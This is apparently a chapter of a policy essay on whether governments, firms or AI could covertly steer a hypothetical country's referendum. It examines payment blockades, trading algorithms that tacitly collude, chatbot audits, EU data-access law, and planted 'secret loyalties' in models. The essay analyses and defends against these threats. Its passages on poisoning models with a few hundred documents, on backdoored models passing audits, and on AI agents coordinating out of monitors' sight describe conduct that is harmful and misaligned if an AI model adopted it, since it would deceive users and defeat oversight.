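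In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) report on a meeting of researchers held days before the vote and write that fundamental questions remain about the technology's effectiveness. The tests by NPR and NewsGuard did not measure what voters did after reading the chatbots' answers. To find out, researchers would have to assign voters to differently slanted chatbots before an election and track what they do at the polls, or obtain conversation records that only the companies hold.

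## Whether control of payments, credit and markets gives hidden influence

Control of money can affect a society without changing anyone's mind. If a Halvian newspaper can't take subscriptions, it closes regardless of what its readers think of the president, and they may blame bad management. The evidence on persuasion suggests that a steered feed or chatbot could tip a close vote but couldn't quickly win over a hostile public, so a governing elite that could quietly bankrupt its critics would have a power that control of information doesn't give it.

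Financial steering can be hidden from its target. It can also be known to the target but hidden from the public, or done for a reason nobody outside knows. This second kind of secrecy is hard to keep up against a newspaper, which notices at once when it loses its bank account and can publish the story.

### Refusing to serve a customer

In late 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing confidential cables from American diplomats. WikiLeaks (2011) stated that within ten days Bank of America, Visa, MasterCard, PayPal and Western Union had imposed a financial blockade. A spokesman told the Associated Press (2011) that donations had averaged more than 100,000 euros a month in 2010 and only 6,000 to 7,000 in 2011, a fall of about 94%. Donations might have fallen somewhat anyway, because 2010 was the year of the group's most famous leaks. Even so, five companies had cut off most of the ways to send it money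 without having to delete any documents.

The refusal was public. WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange held a press conference about it, and the group used it to appeal for donations. The reasons for the refusal were less clear. Silicon UK reports that Visa and MasterCard cited suspected illegal activities. According to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Without Credit Card Donations, WikiLeaks Facing Funding Crisis*, PayPal pointed to earlier statements that the site had broken its rules, Visa and Bank of America declined to comment, and MasterCard did not respond.

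WikiLeaks called the blockade a coordinated political attack and, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams (2011), complained that it was "outside of any accountable, public process". These statements don't establish whether American officials asked for the refusals. If they did, the refusals were public but their source was hidden, which would meet half of the disclosure test.

On 14 February 2022 the Canadian government declared a public order emergency over the "Freedom Convoy", a protest in which hundreds of vehicles converged on Ottawa. It openly ordered banks to freeze the assets of designated people and to disclose those assets and any proposed transactions to the police or the intelligence service, as the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026) explains.

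People could discover that their account was frozen by trying to use it, but they had no similar way to discover that their information had been shared. According to legal commentary published on Mondaq, no neutral official had to approve the disclosures, and nobody had to tell people in advance that the authorities would receive their financial details. The most secret part of the Canadian measures was therefore surveillance, which doesn't by itself change what anyone believes or does but could help a government choose whom to pressure.

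Canadian courts later ruled against the government. JURIST (2024) reported that in January 2024 a judge held that freezing the accounts was an unreasonable seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) confirmed that declaring the emergency had been unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority. The first ruling came 23 months after the declaration, and on that timetable a Halvian campaign would have lost the referendum long before it won its case.

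American sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court show how widely businesses can refuse to serve the same person. President Trump authorised the sanctions in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned that August, told *Le Monde* in November that Amazon, PayPal and other American companies had closed his accounts. The US government had published the names and its reasons, so this was open coercion. The coercion is less transparent when a foreign bank that may have no legal duty to comply turns away a sanctioned customer out of caution, without explaining why.

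These refusals were too drastic to hide, whereas the stricter fraud check in Halvia could go unnoticed but has much less effect. It raises the failure rate for small donations to the No campaign from 1% to 4%, so the campaign loses only about 3% of that income even if none of the additional donors whose payments fail tries again.

A campaign that counted its failed donations could also detect a rise in the failure rate. With 10,000 attempted donations, a 1% failure rate would produce about 100 failures, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 130. A 4% rate would produce about 400. A single donor couldn't detect the rise from one failed payment. The campaign would still need the Yes campaign's figures to rule out a stricter check for everyone.

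### Loans and advertisements

A lender can harm a newspaper without refusing it outright. If the lender recovers nothing from borrowers who default, and ignoring its other costs, it breaks even when

interest rate = (1 + cost of funds) / (1 − chance of default) − 1

Suppose a Halvian newspaper wants to borrow 10 million for a year and the bank's own funds cost 5%. If a model estimates the newspaper's chance of default at 2%, the break-even rate is 7.1%. If the model estimates it at 8%, the rate is 14.1%, which costs the newspaper about 700,000 more. A bank that rejected every applicant with an estimated chance of default above 5% would not lend to the newspaper in the second case.

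A bank's lending model could help a government weaken critical newspapers even if nobody at the bank dislikes them or has spoken to the government. Suppose the government stops advertising in critical newspapers and several of them go bankrupt. A model trained on those bankruptcies would accurately rate critical newspapers as bad risks. The bank would then charge them more to borrow, which would make further bankruptcies more likely.

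There doesn't appear to be a documented case of a lender using a risk model to deny credit to a news outlet for political reasons. American lenders also generally have to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal, or tell them how to get those reasons. But in this example, the bank could truthfully cite falling revenue, and the newspaper would learn little about why the model weighed it so heavily.

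Online advertising is a real example. When a web page loads, software auctions its advertising space in a fraction of a second. Many advertisers use brand-safety filters to avoid pages that might embarrass them. A filter may block any page that contains a word such as "shooting", or every page on a site that a rating organisation has marked as unsuitable. The publisher then receives fewer bids and lower prices but may not know that a filter is the cause, and readers just see different advertisements.

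In April 2024 Freddie Sayers, who runs the British site UnHerd, wrote that it had been receiving only 2% to 6% of the advertising revenue normally expected for an audience of its size. He traced the shortfall to the Global Disinformation Index, a rating organisation that had put UnHerd on its exclusion list. The organisation, whose past funders included the British government, objected to some of the site's articles on transgender issues.

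This is the publisher's own account, and it doesn't show that any government asked for the rating. But the case is closer to hidden influence than the refusals are, because for a time the publisher didn't know why advertisers were staying away. A site without other income might have closed before finding out.

### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Prices are harder for one person to dictate because many people's trades go into them, but AI might distort them without anyone ordering it to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs that learn by trial and error would stop competing with each other when they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate.

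In the simulated market, a few speculators know what an asset is really worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and another group of investors responds to the price but not to news about the asset's value. A market maker, a dealer who sets the price and trades with everyone, can see the total orders from speculators and noise traders but can't tell them apart. Heavy buying raises the price. A speculator earns

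profit = (true value − price) × quantity bought

Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth 12 more than its usual price, and that each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8, and each makes (12 − 8) × 4 = 16. If each bought only 3 units, the price would rise by 6 and each would make 18, which maximizes their combined profit. But each has a reason to cheat, because one who bought 4.5 units while the other bought 3 would make 20.25 and leave the other with 13.5.

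The researchers replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. Each program keeps a table of estimates of how good each possible trade is in each situation. After a trade, it updates one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The program trades mostly at random at first, then increasingly chooses the trade with the highest estimate. It receives the previous price and the asset's previous and current values, but not the other program's orders. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

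With little random trading, two programs scored an average of about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, a group that acts together to maximise its joint profit. Their profits were about 10% higher than under competition, equivalent to making about 17.5 in the example instead of 16. Most of the money came from the investors who ignored news.

Where there was little random trading and many of those investors, the programs had learned to punish each other. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period, both traded aggressively in the next and both lost money. The programs used the previous price to detect aggressive trading, and when the researchers removed that price from their inputs, the score fell to zero.

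With a lot of random trading, neither program responded when the other traded more aggressively. They still made more than competitive profits because of a flaw in how they learn. If a large order loses a lot of money through bad luck, the program gives it a low estimate and stops trying it, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If a large order gets lucky, the program keeps using it until further results bring the estimate down. Both programs end up trading too cautiously, which raises the profits of both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

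Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper says there was no agreement, communication or intent. The investors on the other side lose money whatever the behaviour is called, but the cause affects what a regulator could do. Limiting the programs' memory might stop them punishing each other, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make the learning flaw worse.

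### Whether anyone enforces the restraint

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tell these causes apart by copying a running market, forcing one trader in the copy to deviate from its strategy, and comparing how its rival behaves in both versions. In their trading market, Q-learning programs earned profits 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. But the rival never reacted to the deviation, and deviating was profitable. Tran and Yu attribute the high profits to the learning flaw that Dou and colleagues found.

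The results were different in a game where two firms set prices for their customers. When one Q-learning program cut its price, its rival cut its own by 1.3 times as much, and the first program lost money. So Q-learning programs can learn to enforce high prices, but high profits alone don't show that they have.

Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only one punished a rival for cutting prices. Others reached cartel-like prices through crude rules that ignored the market. One sign of this was that their results changed when the researchers multiplied all the prices by ten, which shouldn't affect a real cartel. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so a supervisor who read their notes could wrongly infer a conspiracy.

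Coordination also seems to need a few similar traders. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested language models that set prices and were told to value future profits highly. Prices rose 22% above the competitive level with two agents and 36% with three, but only 3% with five. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented lasting coordination. A market with many firms using different systems would therefore be harder to distort in this way.

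The most important result for hidden influence is that AI systems can jointly hold back without exchanging messages, so someone who monitored only their communications would miss it. This gives some support to the fear that separate copies of a misaligned AI could push several channels in the same direction without an organiser.

But the experiments provide little evidence about politics. The researchers gave each program the goal of maximising its own trading profit, and it could choose only the size of its order. Its profit didn't depend on who governed, and it had no way to affect voters. The simulations also took about 20 million to 50 billion periods to settle. Firms could train programs in simulated markets first, as hedge funds often do, but the programs might not behave the same way in a live market.

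There could be an indirect political effect, because ministers watch government bond prices for signs that investors dislike a budget. In the example with two speculators, the price reflects two-thirds of the news when they compete (8 out of 12) and half when they hold back (6 out of 12). If trading in Halvia's bonds worked this way, the finance minister would get a weaker warning about a bad budget, but that wouldn't obviously favour the president or his opponents.

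### Who votes the shares

Shareholder votes are a more direct source of power over companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the largest managers of index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three together held about a fifth of the shares in large American companies and cast about a quarter of the votes.

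Their share of the votes is larger than their share of the stock because many other shareholders don't vote. If the three hold 20 of a company's 100 shares and vote them all, and the owners of 60 of the other 80 shares vote, the three have 20 of 80 votes, or 25%.

This doesn't give them control of every channel. A special class of shares gives Mark Zuckerberg most of the votes at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, so he would win even if every index fund voted against him.

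JPMorgan switched to its own AI tool while the advisers it dropped were under political pressure. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2026) describes congressional meetings about these advisers in 2025 and actions against them by several states. Torrenzano notes that the bank's decision came days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to investigate the advisers. The timing doesn't show that the order caused the switch, and The Daily Upside reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had long been hinting at such a move.

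Someone could use a tool like this politically by changing how it assesses one kind of proposal, such as a request for a company to disclose its political donations. The portfolio managers would see an ordinary recommendation among thousands. According to JPMorgan's memo, the tool analyses proprietary data, so outsiders would find it hard to check the reasoning.

American funds have to publish their votes every year, so a sudden change on political donations would show up in those records. The software behind the votes is opaque, but there is no evidence that JPMorgan has used it for political ends.

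Investors could take back some of this power by casting their own votes. Torrenzano wants all large fund managers to let them do so, but reports that only 8% of BlackRock's funds do and that many individual shareholders ignore the notices. In September 2025 American regulators approved a programme that lets individual shareholders choose to have their votes automatically follow the board's recommendations. A convenient default like this can move votes without persuading anyone, though the influence isn't hidden, because investors know what they are agreeing to.

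### Shared software and a few suppliers

BlackRock also sells Aladdin, a platform that helps investors manage trades and estimate how their holdings would fare if, for example, interest rates rose. Competing fund managers use it too. In 2020 the *Financial Times* counted $21.6 trillion of assets on the platform from just a third of its clients.

A small change to such a platform could affect many investors at once. If the platform overstated the risk of lending to independent Halvian newspapers, several fund managers might sell the newspapers' bonds, each believing the decision was their own. There is no public evidence that BlackRock has biased Aladdin in this way. Aladdin's clients also employ their own analysts, who could compare its estimates with other models or with later outcomes.

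Such comparisons help less as more firms rely on the same model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can produce sensible prices from poor individual decisions if the traders' mistakes are independent. Suppose 100 traders each misjudge a share's value by about 10 in random directions. Their average will typically be off by only about 1. If they all use the same model and make the same mistake, their average will be off by 10, however many traders there are.

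In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that reliance on a small number of AI suppliers could create risks for the whole financial system, and that similar models could lead firms to take similar positions. Its 2024 survey with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the top three suppliers accounted for 44% of the outside model providers that firms named. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, also examined reliance on a few AI suppliers in an October 2025 report.

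These warnings mainly concern failures, cyberattacks and market crashes, but they also show that an attacker or a dishonest supplier might not need to tamper with each bank separately. They are not evidence that anyone has used a supplier's position for political ends.

### Records, rivals and supervisors

Sceptics can point out that financial firms keep detailed records, which outsiders have used to find suspicious patterns. In the early 1990s, dealers on NASDAQ, an American stock market, could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz, whose work Dou and colleagues cite, found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares the dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as one-eighth or three-eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, which raised dealers' profits.

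Christie and Schultz found from prices alone, without a leaked memo, that dealers were avoiding odd eighths of a dollar. After newspapers reported this in May 1994, dealers in several large companies' shares quickly began to use them. Securities firms later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit. But the price records hadn't protected investors until somebody thought to look for that pattern.

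Rivals can also profit from correcting a distorted price. If steering made a Halvian company's shares 5% too cheap, a fund that bought 100 million worth could expect to make about 5 million when the price recovered. Somebody who notices a slant in a chatbot's answers has no similar way to profit, so the sceptics have a stronger case in markets than in news.

The profit motive helps customers less when payment companies refuse to serve them. Assuming a 3% fee for illustration, a company handling WikiLeaks's 100,000 euros a month would have earned only 3,000 euros a month, which is little reward for angering a government or a card network. Silicon UK reports that another processor reopened card donations in July 2011, but WikiLeaks was still appealing for help against the blockade that October.

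Supervisors are most useful when a private firm is exerting the influence. They may be much less useful when the government is, since they belong to the state or depend on it. In Canada the government itself ordered accounts frozen, and courts rather than supervisors ruled against it. Trading programs pose a different problem. Competition law focuses on communication or shared intent, so Dou and colleagues argue that it largely fails to cover programs that coordinate without either.

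### What money adds

Refusal of service has the strongest record of political use, but the target can usually see it, and often so can everyone else. The reason for the refusal can stay hidden, as can an official's request for it. Credit scores and advertising filters are easier to hide. The UnHerd case shows that a filter can cut a publisher's income without the publisher knowing, but there is little evidence that governments have used either tool to silence critics. Trading programs could coordinate without even their owners knowing, but any link to politics is speculative. American funds' shareholder votes are public, but the AI software behind some of them is opaque, and there is no documented case of anyone using it for political influence.

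The most useful hidden option for Halvia's president would probably be to reduce a critical newspaper's income. He wouldn't have to persuade its readers, and if it closed, he would face one fewer independent outlet. This would add to control of information but not replace it, because other outlets could still report what had happened. It would also work too slowly to be of much use in the six weeks before a referendum.

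This evidence better supports the view that an elite could steer a society than the view that a misaligned AI could, because people made the decisions in the political cases and the AI experiments had no political aim. The argument about drift depends much less on secrecy. If a government no longer needed its workers' taxes, the workers would lose bargaining power even if every payment, loan and shareholder vote were public.

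## Whether hidden steering would be found out

To expose the steering in Halvia, somebody would have to show that a channel favours the Yes campaign and then find out who arranged it, all in the six weeks before the vote. Exposure after the vote could still disgrace the president, but by then he would have his longer term and perhaps some say in who investigates him.

### How the Grok cases came to light

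Ordinary users exposed both Grok cases. They noticed the replies about South Africa within hours, and xAI published its explanation the next day. The app displayed Grok 4's searches while it worked, and within about two days of its release in July, users spotted it looking up Musk's opinions. xAI gave its account of the cause within a week.

People caught both Grok cases without statistics, because the first was wildly off topic and the second left visible signs on the screen. Halvia's operator could avoid both mistakes by changing only the answers about the referendum and hiding how the model reaches them. The Grok cases are good evidence that the public catches clumsy steering quickly, but not that it would catch careful steering, because the known cases exclude any slant that nobody noticed.

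Careful cheating in software can go undetected for years. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in America with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Official laboratory tests missed the cheating for about six years. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found that the cars polluted more there than in the tests, and American regulators made the cheating public in September 2015.

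People who compare a chatbot's answers with friends can still miss hidden steering. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two Halvians who ask the same question will get different answers even from an honest chatbot. If both answers open with political stability, the friends may well take the agreement as a sign that the chatbot is right.

### How many questions an auditor has to ask

An outside auditor can put thousands of questions to a chatbot and look for a pattern. One way is to ask in pairs. The auditor requests the best case for Yes and the best case for No in otherwise identical words, and a judge records which answer is stronger. With a neutral chatbot, the Yes answer should win about half the time. If it wins 60% of the time, the chatbot has a 10-point tilt. The number of pairs needed to detect a tilt *d* is roughly

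n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of audits of a neutral chatbot, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of catching a real tilt. The 0.25 is the variance of a fifty-fifty outcome.

| Tilt | Pairs needed | Pairs needed on each date to compare two dates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 | 392 |
| 5 points | 784 | 1,568 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 39,200 |

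Detecting a tilt one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many pairs. With 24 pairs, the number of questions NewsGuard put to each chatbot, an auditor could reliably detect a tilt only if it were nearly 30 points or larger.

At one cent per answer, 19,600 pairs would cost less than $400. The harder problem is knowing what a neutral chatbot would score. If the Yes case is slightly easier to argue, or the judge slightly prefers it, an unsteered chatbot will also score 51%, and asking more questions will only measure that error more precisely. An auditor can get around this by comparing the chatbot with itself at an earlier date, since a constant error cancels out. That takes twice as many pairs on each date, and someone must have taken the earlier measurement before the steering began.

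The smallest slants are also the least useful to the president. Suppose each of the chatbot's 6 million users asks one question about the referendum. A 1-point tilt turns 60,000 answers towards Yes. If one in ten of the people who read those answers then changed sides, as in the Canadian and Polish experiments, the president would gain 6,000 votes. With 6 million people voting, he needs 30,000. A 10-point tilt could bring him 60,000, but an auditor could find it with 196 pairs.

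This is generous to the president, because those experiments tested open persuasion and some readers already support him. So over six weeks, a slant small enough to go undetected in a competent audit would probably be too small to win the vote. Over ten years and many subjects, a 1-point slant could matter more, though auditors would also have more time to find it.

An operator could make an audit harder by steering only users in Halvia, or only in the last few days before the vote. Auditors would have to use accounts that look like those of ordinary Halvians and keep asking questions until the polls closed. This kind of audit doesn't work for the president's private assistant, because nobody outside his office can question it.

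### What researchers can get from platforms

Outsiders may be able to count how many people saw a post on a feed, but they can't tell why. If posts for the No campaign in a referendum reach fewer people, the ranking system may be multiplying their scores by 0.9, or users may just find them dull. Outsiders would need the company's own records to find out which.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal claim to some of these records. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about a tenth or more of the EU's population uses each month. Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that these companies must assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, undergo independent audits, give researchers data and explain their algorithms to regulators. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

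*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of access to platform data. Since 2023, researchers have been able to ask platforms for data that is already public, such as posts, in a form that software can analyse. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through national regulators for non-public data. The public data might reveal a network of fake accounts, but someone looking for the 0.9 would probably need the non-public data.

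Even public data has been hard to get from X. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the European Commission found X accepted only 4.7% of requests. Anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 a month. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for limiting access to this data.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to data and stop forbidding them to collect public data themselves. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) also reports that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the audit measures insufficient. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes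 a tracker in which researchers share their correspondence with platforms. X had not given direct access to any applicant in the tracker. A court case could still overturn the obligations behind the plan. X may be an outlier, since a conference report on snurb.info says that TikTok approved about three-quarters of the applications that researchers reported.

Courts can act faster than regulators. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data to study risks before Hungary's elections. The group had lost an earlier case about a German election because the court found it had waited too long to sue. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues explain that German courts can treat a delay of more than one to two months as a sign that a case isn't urgent. Researchers therefore have to suspect a problem before they have the data that would confirm it.

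Access to non-public data has been even slower. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an attempt to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing on TikTok seemed to have boosted some candidates. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven criteria. The researchers worked full time at two universities but failed to prove that they were researchers because their documents were in the wrong language.

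On that timetable, a Halvian team that applied on the first day of the campaign would be refused about ten weeks after the vote. Getting the data might take longer, because after a regulator orders access, the company can ask for changes and the parties can go to mediation, according to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had yet obtained data.

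Even researchers who get platform data may not see everything users saw. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, cites studies in which the platforms' research tools left out about half of the content shown on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Audits may also miss a temporary change, such as one made before a referendum. TikTok's auditors could not verify whether the company had changed its systems during the period they were examining.

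On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* lists a yearly outside audit and data access for vetted researchers among the new duties.

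ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is based on its search function, and how far the designation covers answers given without a web search is unclear. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. A slant that an operator adds through the system prompt affects both kinds of answer, so limiting the designation to search answers would leave a large gap in oversight.

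The law also doesn't cover payments and credit, which financial supervisors check, and it protects only people in the EU. Elsewhere, researchers have lost access to social media data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X ended its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, in 2024.

### Looking inside the model

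Some kinds of steering are easier to find by examining how a company built its model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend keeping records of where training data came from, filtering it for tampering, and searching the trained model for suspicious patterns as well as questioning it. They consider political bias the least worrying result of tampering because standard tests can detect it fairly easily. That is reasonable for a 10-point tilt but less so for a 1-point tilt, which is harder to detect. They worry more about a model with a secret loyalty that uses its own judgement to serve that loyalty across many situations, though they think current models are not capable of this.

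Inspecting the training data works best when there is a lot to find, as with the state media articles that Waight and colleagues traced, because a few planted documents are easy to miss. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden behaviour. If a training set contained a billion documents and an auditor read a random million of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 250 would be 22%. An instruction in a system prompt would leave no trace in the training data.

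Many developers publish a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. If the specification promises political neutrality, a slant measured in the model breaks that promise, and a broken promise is easier to explain to the public than a statistical result. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, accepts that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with loyalties that a company discloses in such a document. Secret loyalties are meant to escape that scrutiny, so countering them requires technical defences. Researchers have planted secret loyalties in test models that then passed outside audits.

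The paper still calls the problem tractable, because every secret loyalty has a principal. An auditor can therefore list the people and governments with the means and motive to plant one, and test whether the model treats any of them better than comparable people or governments. With 25 names on the list, a model with no secret loyalty would produce about one false alarm at the 5% threshold. Tightening the threshold to 0.2% would keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, and would raise the number of pairs needed to detect a 10-point tilt only from 196 to about 386 per name. Nobody can draw up a similar list for a misaligned AI, because its goals could be almost anything.

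Defenders have other advantages against a planted loyalty. They can plant loyalties in their own test models and learn what traces these leave. Somebody also has to order the planting, and if that person uses AI researchers, the instructions will probably be in plain language that a monitor can read. Once a company identifies the culprit, it can remove that person's access and retrain the model, whereas a misaligned model's replacement might go wrong in the same way.

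Comparing rival models can also help expose hidden steering. It would be hard for one principal to infiltrate every leading AI company, so a model with a secret loyalty should give different answers from its competitors wherever that principal's interests are at stake. Comparison is less useful against misalignment, since the same training difficulties could affect every model. It can also miss a slant from shared training data. If every chatbot was trained on the same Halvian state broadcaster's reports, their answers will all favour the president.

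Most of these advantages depend on the defenders having access to the model and its records and being independent of the attacker. A security team is much better placed to catch a rogue engineer or a foreign spy than its own chief executive, who can decide which logs the company keeps and who reads them.

### People who know

A statistical audit can show that a chatbot favours Yes, but not whether the president's office ordered the slant or it arose by accident in training. Someone who received such an order can reveal it. In Peru, the bookkeeper's tape showed who had paid whom, which no study of the evening news could have shown. Exposure by an insider becomes less likely as fewer people are involved. If the slant came from drift or from a misaligned AI, there may be no insider who knows about it.

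Legal protection for insiders who report hidden steering is limited. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids large AI developers to punish employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An engineer who had seen an instruction to put political stability first would have trouble fitting it into that definition. Her best hope might be to show that the company had breached the act by lying in a safety document it requires.

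Outside evaluators could see some of what insiders see. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could in principle read a system prompt on the day it changed, so this could be the fastest of the formal checks. But these promises are voluntary, and an evaluator allowed to look only for dangers such as cyberattacks would have no reason to read what the chatbot tells Halvians about a referendum.

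### When the government is the principal

Audits, data access and whistleblower protection have the same weakness as financial supervision if the president's office ordered the steering, because the authorities that enforce them may answer to the president. He could appoint a friendly regulator, leave researchers' applications for data unanswered, or classify the order so that an engineer who revealed it would be committing a crime.

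Powers meant to expose hidden steering could even help someone to steer. A regulator that can demand an explanation of an algorithm and impose large fines can also let a company know, without putting anything in writing, which changes the regulator wants. American Republicans accuse the EU of something similar. Members of Congress who published the European Commission's decision on X in January 2026 called it a "secret censorship decision". Marsh and Seiling reply that the data access part of the decision concerns only data that anyone can already see on X or buy from it. They are convincing on that point, but a government with fewer checks than the Commission could abuse the same powers.

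Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to run exercises in which teams from its intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies. Those agencies probably know more than anyone else about how a foreign state would tamper with a model, but they would be the wrong choice to look for a loyalty that their own government had planted in one.

Independent courts offer some protection, as they did in Berlin and Canada, though their rulings can come too late. Foreign regulators have less reason to protect Halvia's president, but the EU's Digital Services Act deals with risks within the EU, so it would not cover a slant shown only to Halvians.

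Foreign researchers and journalists don't need anyone's permission to question a chatbot. A university abroad could ask 196 pairs of questions in Halvian in an afternoon, and Halvians living there could lend it their accounts in case the operator gives foreigners a version with less steering. The university would then have to get the result to voters who get their news from the feed and ask the chatbot their questions. In Peru, Channel N could broadcast the tape because it had its own cable subscribers. A Halvian station that reached its audience only through the president's allies might publish the audit but reach hardly anyone.
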